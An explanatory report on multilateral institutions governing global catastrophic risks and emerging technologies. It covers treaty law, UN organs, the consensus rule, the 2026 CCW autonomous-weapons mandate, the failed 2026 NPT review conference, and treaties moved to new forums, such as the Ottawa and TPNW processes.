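# Multilateral institutions and forums for governing global catastrophic risks and emerging technologies

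## The institutions, their parts and the risks they cover

Multilateral institutions are standing bodies that several states set up and govern together, usually with their own staff. The United Nations (UN) is the best known. Others, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), work in a single field. Much of the world's joint work on nuclear war, pandemics, dangerous new technologies and similar threats happens in bodies like these. The rest happens in forums, which are any recurring meetings where states negotiate or discuss issues, with or without an organisation behind them. No single institution is in charge of addressing all these threats. States built the existing ones piecemeal, often in reaction to a particular scare.

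### Catastrophic risks and emerging technologies

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. This definition follows Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who left "serious" undefined, and later writers have set very different thresholds for it. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) uses a threshold that Bostrom and Ćirković suggested, which is harm to tens of millions of people or costs in the trillions of dollars. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, or about 800 million deaths today.

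COVID-19 shows how far apart these definitions are. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster risk office, put its toll at 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1% of humanity. On cost alone the pandemic passes the lower test easily. It misses the 10% line by a factor of about a hundred. Stauffer and colleagues use that line too, but they concede that it is arbitrary, and some researchers would rather have 25%. Institutions mostly do not work with thresholds of this kind. WHO deals with outbreaks of every size, and chemical weapons inspectors may travel to look into a single shell, so the loose wording describes their work better than any percentage does. (Existential risk is a narrower term, for events that could end humanity or bring society down for good.)

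An emerging technology is one whose capabilities and uses are changing faster than the rules that apply to it. Artificial intelligence (AI) and parts of biology are current examples. Treaty drafters can handle this problem fairly well by banning a purpose instead of a list of things. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons prohibit any use of biology or chemistry for non-peaceful ends, and their members have repeatedly confirmed that the ban extends to new science. The 1972 convention on biological weapons therefore also covers microbes engineered since then. However, banning a purpose does not provide a way to check whether a given laboratory is complying.

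### Treaties and how they come into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Conventions, covenants and charters are therefore all treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four tests: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must have the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. Intention is the hardest test to apply. Governments often choose the title "declaration" to show that they are not taking on legal duties, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Yet the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, because Britain and China meant it to bind them.

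A binding instrument creates legal duties for the states that join it, while a non-binding one creates only political commitments. Members of a binding treaty can also adopt non-binding decisions, such as the 2010 decision against large-scale climate engineering under the Convention on Biological Diversity. A protocol is a further treaty attached to an existing one, and states join it separately. Negotiators can therefore get many states to join a vague framework first and add hard obligations later, as they did for the ozone layer with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

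Getting from a draft to a legal duty takes several steps:

1. **Adoption.** Negotiators settle the text. At a conference called for the purpose the default rule is a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, though many disarmament forums insist on consensus, a decision without a vote because no participating state formally objects.
2. **Signature.** For most weighty treaties a signature does not yet bind the state. It does oblige the state, in good faith, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
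3. **Ratification.** The state now consents to be bound. The interval since signature gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can usually accede later, with the same effect.
4. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect once it meets the condition written into its own text, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes with particular states among them.

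A state may also attach a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids it or it would undermine the treaty's purpose. A state party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force.

A treaty can take decades to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and needs ratification by all 44 states named in an annex. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so it is still not in force. In the meantime, a preparatory commission runs the treaty's worldwide monitoring network.

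### The parts of a treaty regime

Once a large treaty is in force, its members set up bodies and hold regular meetings to run it. Specialists call the treaty and these arrangements together a regime. The conference of the parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, makes the final decisions on budgets, rules and new protocols. Under the climate and chemical weapons treaties, it meets every year. A review conference, usually held every five years, examines how the treaty is working. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention both follow this longer cycle.

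An executive council is a smaller group of member states that makes decisions between full conferences. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has one with 41 seats. The secretariat is the permanent staff. It prepares meetings, handles states' reports and, in a few regimes, employs inspectors. Expert groups are made up of either scientists who give advice, as on the OPCW's scientific advisory board, or government delegations that negotiate, as in the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons.

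Regimes with similar aims can have very different levels of institutional support. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban an entire class of weapon. When Rhodes and Kemp did their research, the OPCW, which implements the chemical convention, had around 500 staff and about €70 million a year. The biological convention had no organisation, only a support unit of three people.

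### What the main organs of the United Nations can do

The UN's main organs work alongside these regimes and have only partial authority over them. All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. The Assembly can debate almost anything, approve the UN's budget, create new bodies, start treaty negotiations and adopt the resulting text. It cannot legislate, so it can only make recommendations to states. Its First Committee, where every member also has a seat, handles disarmament and international security and votes on draft resolutions each autumn before the full Assembly does. These votes are a good gauge of states' opinions, but they create no legal duties. On 6 November 2024, for example, 165 states backed a resolution on military AI and two opposed it, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026).

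Unlike the Assembly, the 15-member Security Council can take decisions that bind every UN member, impose sanctions and authorise force. In 2004 it obliged all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups (resolution 1540), and no parliament had to ratify the rule. However, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any such decision. The Global Challenges Foundation partly blames years of deadlock among these five for the failure to hold anyone to account promptly for chemical attacks in Syria.

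The Economic and Social Council, which has 54 elected members, coordinates the UN's economic, social and health work. It can commission studies and make recommendations, but it cannot compel states to act. It is relevant here mostly because it grants non-governmental organisations consultative status, which lets them attend UN meetings.

### Which body handles which risk

In the table, "binding" means binding on the states that have joined, and "power to inspect" means a right to send people to look at sites.

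| Risk | Main body | Legal basis | Binding or not | Power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | IAEA; NPT review conferences; Security Council | NPT (1968) and safeguards agreements | Binding | Yes, over nuclear material in states that have renounced the weapons; not over existing arsenals |
| Chemical weapons | OPCW | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Binding | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Meetings of the state parties, with a small support unit | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Binding | None |
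| Autonomous weapons | Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980), which has no protocol on them | No binding rule specific to these weapons | None |
| Pandemics | WHO | International Health Regulations (2005); Pandemic Agreement (adopted 2025) | Regulations binding; the agreement only once in force | None without the state's consent |
| AI in civilian use | No lead body; General Assembly, OECD, summits | Resolutions and declarations; no worldwide treaty | Not binding | None |
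| Climate change | Conference of the parties to the UN climate convention | Framework Convention (1992); Paris Agreement (2015) | Binding, but each state sets its own emissions target | None; experts review national reports |
| Climate intervention | None | Biodiversity convention decision (2010); 1976 treaty on hostile environmental modification | Decision not binding; treaty binding, for hostile uses only | None |
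| Asteroids | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, with a warning network and a mission planning group | General Assembly resolutions | Not binding | Not applicable |

Of the arrangements in the table, only the nuclear and chemical ones have standing inspectorates. Legal force is a poor guide to how well an arrangement works. The biological weapons treaty binds its members as firmly as the chemical one but has no inspectorate to check their compliance. The asteroid bodies have almost no legal force, yet they warned every UN member state about a worrying object in early 2025, as planned.

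### Two assessments, six years apart

Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, published the broadest survey of these institutions in January 2020. It covers eight hazards: AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), super-volcanic eruptions, unknown risks, and a combined category for pandemics and biological and chemical warfare. It also covers two drivers, inequality and ecological collapse, which are background conditions that leave societies more exposed to any shock. For each hazard and driver, the survey maps the treaties, organisations and expert networks working on it, and identifies what they cover, what they miss and what needs attention.

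CSER's *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020) reports clusters of dedicated rules for nuclear war, for climate change, and for pandemics and biological and chemical warfare, which it groups together. In nearly every other area, Kemp and Rhodes found more gaps than effective policy. Super-volcanoes are perhaps the oddest gap, since no world body has a mandate to manage volcanic risk. The paper puts the frequency of such eruptions at about one in 17,000 years, compared with one in several hundred thousand for a globally catastrophic asteroid. The areas with dedicated rules also had gaps. Climate treaties aimed at average warming and had no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point, a threshold past which part of the climate system shifts abruptly and often permanently. Arms treaties had cut nuclear stockpiles, but not enough to make a nuclear winter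 unlikely after an all-out war, and hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath.

Their one clear success was the ozone layer. In the version printed in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Rhodes and Kemp attribute this largely to the Montreal Protocol's enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trading the banned substances with countries that stay outside it. Few of the regimes in the table have anything similar.

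The survey's verdicts are the judgement of two researchers, who used no scoring method and say it is unclear on what basis one area could be compared with another. For example, the summary lists asteroids among the neglected risks, while the chapter calls the detection and warning work good and finds the weakness in preparing for an actual impact. The survey appeared within days of the first reports of the outbreak that became COVID-19. It rated the breadth of coverage for disease as good, but also warned that countries were badly unprepared to contain a serious outbreak. The warning predicted what followed better than the rating did, which suggests that the number of treaties and agencies is a poor guide to performance.

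The 2026 report from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish-founded body that campaigns for stronger global governance, covers fewer risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. It has no chapters on pandemics, volcanoes or solar geoengineering, so it cannot show whether those gaps have closed. Kemp and Rhodes worried most about risks that nobody governed, but on the subjects both cover, the foundation's contributors describe governance weakening in the areas with the most law. They report strain in all three treaties on weapons of mass destruction, repeated use of riot control agents in the war in Ukraine, and a world stockpile of an estimated 12,241 nuclear weapons, which experts expect to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The contributors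 also note that governments have met only about a tenth of the hundreds of global environmental targets they agreed. Military AI still has no universal rules, although there have been summits and voluntary principles, one version of which more than 50 states have endorsed.

These two opinions are not independent. CSER's researchers wrote the 2020 survey for the same foundation, and the 2026 asteroid chapter describes the performance of the UN office its author works for. The deterioration in arms control is nonetheless a matter of public record.

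The foundation's *A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026) points out that governments mobilise together once the chance of an asteroid impact passes 1%, but have no comparable arrangement for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation, which it considers far more likely. The comparison fairly describes which risk has an alarm, but it is a weaker guide to what states could build next. Nobody profits from an asteroid, and a few space agencies could fly the mission to deflect one. Preventing a climate tipping point would require every large economy to change how it produces energy and food, and an alarm would not settle who pays for that.

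## Decisions by consensus, and how one state can stop them

Most bodies that negotiate on weapons decide by consensus, which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines as "the absence of any formal objection". Nobody has to support a text for it to pass. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, then read out a statement about the parts it rejects.

### Consensus, unanimity, votes and vetoes

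Unanimity is stricter than consensus, because every state must vote in favour. Consensus can be reached without a meeting through a "silence procedure", in which a text is circulated in writing and passes if nobody objects before a deadline. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) chose a chair this way in 2025, after three groups of states had failed to find a candidate. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records that the Ugandan ambassador was nominated on the condition that the annual meeting be cut to one day with no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

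Under majority voting, the losing side cannot stop a decision, so the General Assembly can pass resolutions that the United States or Russia opposes. The Security Council combines majority voting with a veto. Its decisions need nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them by voting against. An abstention does not count as a veto, and permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to discuss a subject.

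Consensus in effect gives every member a veto, and diplomats often describe it that way. This veto is broader than the one in the Security Council because any member can use it, on the agenda as well as on the result. It is also less visible. A permanent member of the Council has to vote against a draft resolution in public, whereas a chair working by consensus who expects an objection will often withdraw the text before anyone has to object.

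### How the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works

The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty, and its protocols contain the rules. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins. The convention has 128 parties, including the major military powers.

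The parties meet once a year and hold a review conference every five years. At either meeting, they can assign a task to a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may attend and which can only make recommendations.

A new protocol therefore requires consensus three times: when the parties write the group's mandate, when the group adopts its report, and when the parties adopt the protocol. Even then it takes effect only once 20 states have joined it. The protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted in 1995 before any army had used such a weapon, had 111 parties in May 2026. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, is from 2003.

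### The autonomous weapons talks from 2013 to September 2026

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. Three rounds of informal talks followed, and the review conference of December 2016 set up a formal expert group. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. This is the law of armed conflict, which includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The 2021 review conference could not agree to start negotiations and extended the expert group's work.

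The group's task next changed substantially in 2023, when the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed for either a treaty or a guide to good practice, so that both camps could accept it. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as states commented. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and also held many informal consultations. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the text was good enough to begin negotiating from. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

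The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents, in Japanese. The report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, and excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. Under the report, states should operate these weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an attack, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much, and responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine.

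Even this much agreement required concessions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held days later, Brazil's delegate complained that the final version had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier draft. The language on prohibitions was weaker too. Austria blamed a few delegations for introducing fundamental changes at the last minute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law, judged that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on the content of any ban or restriction. The report included neither of the two prohibitions the ICRC wanted, one on autonomous weapons that target people and the other on those whose behaviour nobody can predict.

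The American delegate saw the same outcome as a success, mainly because states had agreed on a description of the weapons after years of failing to do so. Both assessments are fair. Any future treaty would need a shared description, but a government that already accepted the law of armed conflict took on very little by agreeing to the rest.

### What each side wanted in November

The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and had to decide what the group should do next. The proposals differed widely.

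| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 days a year |
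| Russia | Further discussion | None | Not specified |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that Elmer Schialer wrote the proposal as the designated chair of the committee responsible for new protocols, although people in Geneva called it Peruvian. Peru had been more cautious in its own statement in September, asking for a mandate bold enough to allow progress but balanced enough to win broad support.

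European states took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year. Switzerland also aimed for binding rules, but was open to combining them with political commitments. France could support a mandate to negotiate and said it would work towards whatever could win consensus. The British delegate asked for a mandate that built on the September report and did not mention negotiations.

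The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia's delegate had gone further at the September meeting, saying that existing law fully covers these weapons, that there was no convincing case for extra restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Russia thought the group should remain a place for discussion.

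The number of states that wanted binding rules depends on the source and on what is counted. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. In October, 163 states had voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for negotiations on "an instrument", with five against, but that wording did not commit them to a binding one. By any of these counts, the United States and Russia were in a small minority.

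### The last night and the mandate

Russia blocked the conference agenda on the Monday, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document does not record who objected or why, so the public knows about the closed sessions only through delegates and reporters. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He openly favours a treaty, and his account of Russia's motives relies on what delegates told him in the corridors, but the wording changes he lists are consistent with the text the parties adopted.

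By Thursday evening the key parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework. Later versions changed this to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then dropped the presumption. At about two on Saturday morning the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions were no longer in the text.

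Under the mandate of 21 November, the expert group must draft the instrument, again by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The text is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put that law into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing further. In its report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028, the group must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. In 2027 the group meets in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair reports on progress to the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November. Ten days of talks cost an estimated $348,700. The convention's support unit also gets one extra full-time post.

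So the mandate leaves open the question that had divided states for a decade, along with the content of any prohibition. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The mandate does make some progress. Since 2023 the group's task had been to collect elements for a document, and it now has to write the document and report in 2028, about a year before the deadline that the United States proposed for a first version. But a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028 will require that neither the United States nor Russia objects, as it did in 2026, and neither has given any sign of changing its mind.

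### The third failed nuclear review conference in a row

Six months earlier, the same decision rule had prevented agreement at a much larger meeting. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which ended on 22 May without a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failure largely to paragraph 15 of an eight-page draft, which stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

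The treaty already barred Iran, as a party without nuclear weapons, from acquiring them, so the sentence would have added little law. The dispute was about singling out one country. Diplomats who spoke anonymously said the American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier draft's condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection. Many other states wanted the document to express concern about the finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency's governing board that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The United States and Iran had been arguing since the opening day, when the United States led a long protest against Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

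The conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put the text forward for adoption. He told reporters that he had realised there was no consensus, so no state had blocked it. He said he had other options but chose this one to stay neutral. Putting the draft forward would have forced any state that opposed it to object openly. Opponents might have backed down instead, but that seems unlikely because there were disagreements in more than one section. The conference's rules also allow a two-thirds vote once all efforts at consensus have failed. No review conference has ever used such a vote to adopt a final document, presumably because the document would have little influence on Iran or the United States if either had voted against it.

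The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Each time, a dispute between a few states blocked agreement on everything else the treaty covers, including parts that hardly anyone contested.

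The treaty remains in force and inspections do not depend on a final document, so the immediate damage was smaller than Viet implied in calling a third failure disastrous for the regime. But the parties lost the chance to agree on further steps, and they have not agreed on a new document since 2010. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

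### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body with 65 member states, must agree by consensus on a programme of work every year, so one state can stop the work before it starts. The conference negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and most of the nuclear test ban, but it has not produced a treaty since 1996. In 2009 its members agreed on a programme that included negotiations to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Pakistan then held up the practical arrangements, arguing that a halt would lock in India's larger stock, and the negotiations never began.

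### Should the strongest powers be able to block?

Given this record, it is worth asking why so many governments defend the rule, including several that do not use it to obstruct. At the September meeting India, Japan and South Korea all wanted the autonomous weapons talks to stay in the CCW because the major military powers belong to it. Singapore's delegate came closest to spelling out the reasoning. Binding rules might be the gold standard, he allowed, but a treaty that the states with significant capabilities did not join would hardly be effective. As an argument for consensus it runs roughly as follows:

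1. Rules on a weapon matter most for the states with the strongest armed forces.
2. Those states would stay out of a treaty that others adopted over their objections.
3. Therefore they must be able to block any treaty they are unwilling to join.

How much the strongest states matter depends on the weapon. Their importance is clearest for nuclear arms, since Russia and the United States own close to nine tenths of the warheads. It is less clear for autonomous weapons, because much of the technology is software and commercial drone parts, which small armies and armed groups could still buy if the great powers showed restraint. The Philippines made a related objection in September, saying that the issue concerns every country and should not be mainly a matter for the great military powers. A defender of consensus can reply that the large powers still lead in developing these weapons and that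 Russia is fighting a war in which autonomous weapons have reportedly killed civilians. That reply is good today but will become weaker as the weapons spread.

There is better support for the idea that outvoted powers would stay away. The United States and Russia opposed even a General Assembly resolution in favour of negotiations, and it is hard to imagine either ratifying a treaty negotiated against its will. But states that stay out sometimes join later. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the NPT in 1968 and refused to join until 1992. Consensus also does not guarantee that states will join the treaties they allow to pass. The strongest example in favour of consensus is the blinding laser protocol, which was adopted that way and which all five permanent members of the Security Council have joined. However, none of their armies relied on blinding lasers at the time, and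 the same is no longer true of autonomous weapons.

The argument is weakest in its final step. Even if the strongest powers matter most and would stay away, they can already protect themselves by not joining, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. A right to block also lets them prevent the other parties from adopting rules for themselves within the convention.

Defenders have two answers to this. One is that a protocol would put pressure even on states that never joined, by making the weapon look illegitimate. India warned in September against both stigma and parallel sets of rules. The other is that a protocol could be unfair between rivals. 日本時事新聞 argues that one without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours free. This answer is less persuasive, since Japan could also decline to join. The worry about pressure is more serious,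 but if a treaty can influence powers that stay outside it, their absence does not make it useless, and the argument loses much of its force.

The conclusion is also too narrow to justify the consensus rule. It would support a veto for a handful of military powers, but consensus gives one to all 128 parties of the CCW and to every member of the Conference on Disarmament. Giving every state a veto may be necessary to get them all to take part, since smaller states might never accept an open privilege for the strong. That still would not explain why the veto should extend to agendas and the opening of talks, because a state that fears a bad treaty can wait and refuse the finished text.

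One compromise would be to let a majority open negotiations but still require consensus to adopt the result. Panama raised a similar idea in September when it suggested exploring article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which was adopted by consensus in 1980, so one state could probably still block it. Changing the rules of procedure would also require the parties to agree, and in November they could not agree on any new rules.

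## Moving a treaty out of a blocked forum

International law does not reserve any subject for a particular body. If one state blocks a draft treaty in Geneva, the others can take it elsewhere, which specialists call a change of forum. A government can invite willing states to a conference with its own rules, as happened for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly can also vote to convene a conference open to every UN member, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2017. In both cases, objecting states lose their power to block the treaty, but nobody can make them join it.

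### Landmines, 1995 to 1997

The CCW already had a protocol on mines, and its parties spent much of 1995 and 1996 trying to tighten it. The version they adopted in May 1996 required all antipersonnel mines to be detectable and those laid outside marked and guarded areas to self-destruct, but it did not ban them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six NGOs had founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban. During the talks, its members had begun meeting separately with governments that also wanted one.

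In October 1996 Canada hosted 50 governments in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them back to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines before the end of 1997, which surprised most of the delegations. Austria supplied a draft, and states worked on it over the following months. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 governments signed a declaration in favour of a total ban. Only states that signed the declaration could participate fully in the final talks in Oslo, while others could attend as observers.

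The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997, and its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States, which had not decided to take part until August, asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a nine-year delay and an exemption for antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) attended as an official observer with the right to speak, and lobbied delegations against every exception. The United States gave up its demands on 17 September, and the other states adopted the treaty the next day. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to accept the demands or end the talks without a treaty.

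122 countries signed the Mine Ban Convention in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, allows no reservations, and has been in force since March 1999.

### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2008

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode and later kill people the way mines do. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, the CCW's review conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway immediately announced that it would start its own talks. Of the 49 governments that came to Oslo in February 2007, all but Japan, Poland and Romania promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

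Much of the argument that followed was about which weapons to ban. Britain and several other countries wanted to keep bomblets with a self-destruct device, which their makers said failed about 1% of the time. Norwegian People's Aid, an NGO that clears mines, studied one such type in Lebanon with the Norwegian defence research institute and estimated the real failure rate at around 10%. This study was probably the campaign's most useful contribution, because defence ministries now had to answer a measurement instead of a moral objection. The final text exempts only a few weapons with fewer than ten large submunitions, each able to find a single target. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which NGOs had set up in 2003, also opposed a clause that lets parties fight alongside allies who still use the weapon, but NATO governments insisted on it and it stayed in.

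In Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010. The rival process also affected the CCW. The United States had dropped its opposition to negotiating there by June 2007, and by 2011 the parties had a draft protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. This time supporters of a ban used the consensus rule to block agreement, with about 50 states refusing the draft because it would have given legal cover to weapons that the new treaty prohibited.

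### Nuclear weapons, 2013 to 2017

The nuclear powers could block negotiations in both the Conference on Disarmament and the NPT review conferences. Norway, Mexico and Austria therefore hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, which states could discuss without anyone's permission. After the last conference, Austria launched a pledge to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", as Beatrice Fihn, then head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), recalled in her *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties* (2022). NTI's *Risky Business* describes the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as the product of a decade-long campaign by states without nuclear weapons, ICAN and other civil society groups.

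Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban went to the UN General Assembly instead of holding a private conference. The First Committee voted for negotiations on 27 October 2016 by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed this in December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. Talks took place in New York in March, June and July 2017, and NGOs could attend and speak. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away. The Netherlands attended, mainly because a petition by Dutch campaigners had led its parliament to demand it. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), with only the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

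The TPNW, which entered into force in January 2021, bans the development, testing, possession, hosting and use of nuclear weapons. The first draft did not ban threats to use them, but negotiators added that ban after several delegations and NGOs argued for it. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the parties would give a nuclear-armed state that joined ten years to destroy its arsenal, with up to five more if it met unexpected difficulties.

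### The first review of the nuclear ban

The TPNW's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Agreement was much easier than at the NPT conference in May because no nuclear-armed state was party to the TPNW.

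The declaration rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*), calls on every remaining state to join, and expresses alarm at the modernisation of arsenals. In *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, Melissa Parke (2026) reported that turnout was higher than at any earlier meeting of the parties and that 101 states have signed or joined. Parke now leads ICAN, so the title's enthusiasm is to be expected.

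The conference's most concrete decision created a voluntary mechanism to help people harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons. The treaty makes each party responsible for victims and contaminated land under its jurisdiction or control, and asks the other parties to assist. The first duty therefore falls on countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other states did the testing. The states that tested there are not parties and have no obligations under the treaty, so most of the money has to come from members that had no part in the harm. The conference put off creating an international trust fund.

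*Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), a brief from the London think tank BASIC, argued before the conference that victim assistance would be a key test of the treaty and warned that a focus on procedure could delay real help. By that standard the result is modest, because affected states have a place to bring requests but no dependable source of money to meet them.

### Have the treaties changed the behaviour of states outside them?

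| Treaty | Forum where talks had stalled | Adopted | Membership in late 2026 | Weapons destroyed by members | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | CCW | Oslo, 1997 | 162 parties | Over 55 million mines | 5 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | CCW | Dublin, 2008 | 112 parties | 1.49 million munitions | 1 |
| TPNW | Conference on Disarmament, NPT conferences | New York, 2017 | 101 signatories and parties | None | None |

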